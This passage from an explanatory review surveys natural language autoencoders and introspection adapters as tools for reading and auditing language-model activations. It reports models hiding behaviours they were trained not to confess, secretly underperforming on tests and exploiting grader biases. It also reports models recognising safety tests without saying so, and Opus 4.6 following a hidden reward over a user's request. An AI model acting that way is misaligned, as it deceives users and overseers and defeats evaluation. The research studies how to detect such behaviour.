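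In the next stage, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to turn those descriptions into better guesses. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

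### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Suppose a question about France produces one activation and a question about Germany produces another. The verbalizer could describe them as questions about Rome and Oslo. If the reconstructor learned to turn "Rome" into the France activation and "Oslo" into the Germany one, the reconstruction would be perfect and both descriptions would be false. The verbalizer could also add a false sentence without lowering the score, as long as the reconstructor ignored it.

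Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The warm start makes a code, such as writing "Rome" to mean France, less likely because the verbalizer begins with sensible summaries, but the reconstruction score doesn't rule one out.

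*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial text, where the correct description of every activation was known. With standard training, codes appeared in all five runs. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true statements but got little from the false wording, so the codes were private to each pair of models trained together.

Dingeto also tested a public NLA for Qwen2.5 7B by changing specific statements in its descriptions one at a time. The NLA reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But changing a statement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 statements. The real share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on the general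 subject of the text, so a good score gives little reason to trust a particular detail in a description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But the test would miss the Rome example, because a French translation would still name Rome. They also found that deleting true statements about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This suggests the reconstructor relies more on true content, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual statements.

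Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tracked several of the NLAs' abilities during training. All improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written or what method the model might have used on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced this information.

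### Changing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Opus 4.6's activations at the line break after "grab it", and the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

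To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original description $z$ and the edited one $z'$ through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z).$$

Subtracting removes whatever the two reconstructions have in common. The researchers then added $\Delta$ to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength $\alpha$:

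$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a note saying the line was meant to be slightly humorous. Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more in another layer.

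The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector that changes the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, since a vector for "mouse" might promote that word regardless of what the model had planned. The earlier circuit tracing in Haiku adds support for the description, because it found the same kind of plan without an NLA.

Another experiment avoided directly promoting the word being tested. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it gave odd answers more often. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it must have acted through something related to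 the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a belief about what the grader wants. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector could work like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and didn't appear through Anthropic's public API.

### Tracing replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have been the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

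The researchers examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages. The descriptions also often suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

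This is the most convincing example of an NLA being useful, because its descriptions led the researchers to faulty data, a cause they could check without the NLA by reading ordinary text. The descriptions may still have been wrong about the model's state, which could have been a plan to answer in Russian rather than a belief about the user.

### Invented details and how to read around them

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the target model's input text. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions were most often accurate about the general theme, less often about names, and least often about quotations and other fine details. Most false statements were related to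 the text.

The researchers therefore recommend four precautions:

- Look for themes rather than relying on single details.
- Give more weight to a statement that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, since true statements recur more often.
- Compare statements about the text with the text itself.
- Confirm important conclusions with another method.

These rules come from statements about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether they work as well for statements about the model's reasoning, such as "the model suspects a test". A false statement of that kind could recur simply because the verbalizer tends to produce it.

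Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce fabricated claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward the verbalizer's true statements and penalise its false ones during training. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false statements mainly by becoming vague. For example, it replaced details about a Korean language programme with "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the reward only for a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate with much less of this vagueness.

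### Using the descriptions to audit models

Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

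Steering the model towards suspicion raised these figures, and rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same changes would occur if the activations represented only that a prompt looks artificial. The evidence shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

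Anthropic also ran an auditing game with the bias-exploiting version of Haiku 3.5 that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. The model had learned about the supposed scoring biases from an invented Oxford study in its training data. An AI auditor had to discover why the model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

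The verbalizer in this game was a copy of the altered model, so it also had the invented study in its weights. It might have mentioned the biases partly from its own knowledge, as the readers in Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' experiments did. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA read the secret from an activation, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret.

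Tests with Taboo models avoid this problem when the NLA comes from the original model, which has no secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs unchanged to twelve such models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

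### Adapters that make a model describe its behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, implanting a behaviour in each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an introspection adapter, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. They used the implanted behaviours as the correct answers in training.

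The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The investigator could make up to ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

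The adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training examples. Two models had secretly learned to underperform on tests, and the adapter reported roughly this behaviour in 33% of their answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models without it.

The adapter also describes behaviours better than the reasons for them. On a recreation of the model with the invented Oxford study, it revealed 16 of 52 biases, while the unmodified model revealed two. It never revealed the aim that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from the system that graded the model.

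### Whether descriptions help to predict behaviour

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the situation changed. *Would this change your answer?* tested several tools this way. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

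Claude Opus 4.8 read conversations like this and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Adding access to an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features did not improve its predictions. The tools improved some answers, but cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the model offset those gains. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. Several of the researchers had helped develop these tools, so this isn't an independent test, though they had little reason to want a negative result.

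The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never connected them. *Would this change your answer?* found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the random-number function, a description might include the parameter names and the wrong range without indicating that the names led to the wrong range.

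Bazzani and Mossing's results fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language or the date a book was written more accurately when it was given NLA descriptions than when it was given the text itself. So the activations contained information that the model didn't use well when asked directly. But when Bazzani and Mossing used the descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor a better NLA improved the results. The researchers suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

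### Concepts without words

An NLA can describe only what its verbalizer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible to verbalize. A network might also use a concept that people have no word for.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues found a way to teach such concepts without naming them. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the directions that were uncommon in human play and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

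The researchers then turned positions that strongly activated each direction into puzzles for four grandmasters. The players tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four improved. This suggests that people can learn something from a network's activations even when nobody can translate them into a sentence. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster could also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's.

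The physicist Mario Krenn worries that AI will find solutions that work but that physicists can't understand. In 2025, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors found by a computer search, and physicists didn't yet understand how some of them worked. Translating activations wouldn't help explain those designs, because the diagrams already show every laser and mirror. Physicists still have to work out why those arrangements detect the waves so well.
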